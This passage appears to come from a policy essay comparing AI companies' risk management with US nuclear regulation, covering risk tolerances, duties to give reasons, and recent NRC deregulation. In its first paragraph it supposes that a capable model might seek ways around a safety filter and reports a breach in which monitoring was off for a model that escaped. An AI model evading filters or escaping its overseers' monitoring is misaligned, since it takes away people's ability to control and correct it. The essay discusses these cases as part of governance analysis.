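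AI companies can't yet combine the parts of a risk estimate into a credible yearly chance of catastrophe. An attacker will look for new ways around a filter, and a capable model might too, which makes a filter's failure rate harder to estimate than a pump's. The NRC's guide also concedes that nobody can explicitly calculate how an organisation's own performance affects risk. For AI companies, this gap may be the largest part of the problem. In OpenAI's breach, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and a risk estimate that assumed working monitors would have missed that.

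An AI company could still use a limit on added risk, but not the NRC's numbers. It could set a margin for successful attacks, as in the biology filter example, and treat the link to deaths as a separate judgement. It would need to repeat the measurement much more often than a nuclear plant does. Under the guide, a risk assessment should match the plant as built and operated, and an AI company may replace its model within months.

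Stelling and colleagues want AI companies to state a risk tolerance, which would serve the same purpose as the NRC's numerical limits. But a company that invented a figure to satisfy them would be more precise without knowing any more. Casper and colleagues argue from Challenger that a good record proves little, which supports the NRC's decision to allow only small increases in risk, even in a mature industry. Gallagher's comparison with accounting is about who writes the rules, so it doesn't depend on failure data.

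The duty to give reasons carries over to AI most easily. A company could say that it is changing a commitment, explain what was wrong with the factual claims behind it, and discuss the nearest alternative it rejected. It could also publish a closed list of acceptable excuses before it needs one. None of this requires a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk, but someone outside the company would have to be able to reject a bad explanation.

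Even an independent regulator can come under pressure to loosen its own rules. In May 2025, an executive order directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the aim as faster, more efficient and more consistent decisions. In July 2026, the NRC proposed its largest update to reactor licensing in decades, and its chairman said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks". Anthropic had used similar language five months earlier, when it called its own fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". Power Magazine counted 17 measures in the NRC package, which makes it harder for the public to weigh each one.

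A companion proposal would delete the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The dose limits would stay the same, but plants would no longer have to reduce doses further where they reasonably can. The limits rest on a model in which even small doses carry some risk. Under *State Farm*, the NRC would have to explain why it is no longer worth requiring plants to reduce doses that are already below the limits.

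In November, the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who review reactor safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. The agency says this will help it meet the order's deadlines, and the committee's chairman supports the change. It may well be a better use of scarce experts, but that depends on how often they found serious problems in designs not considered new.
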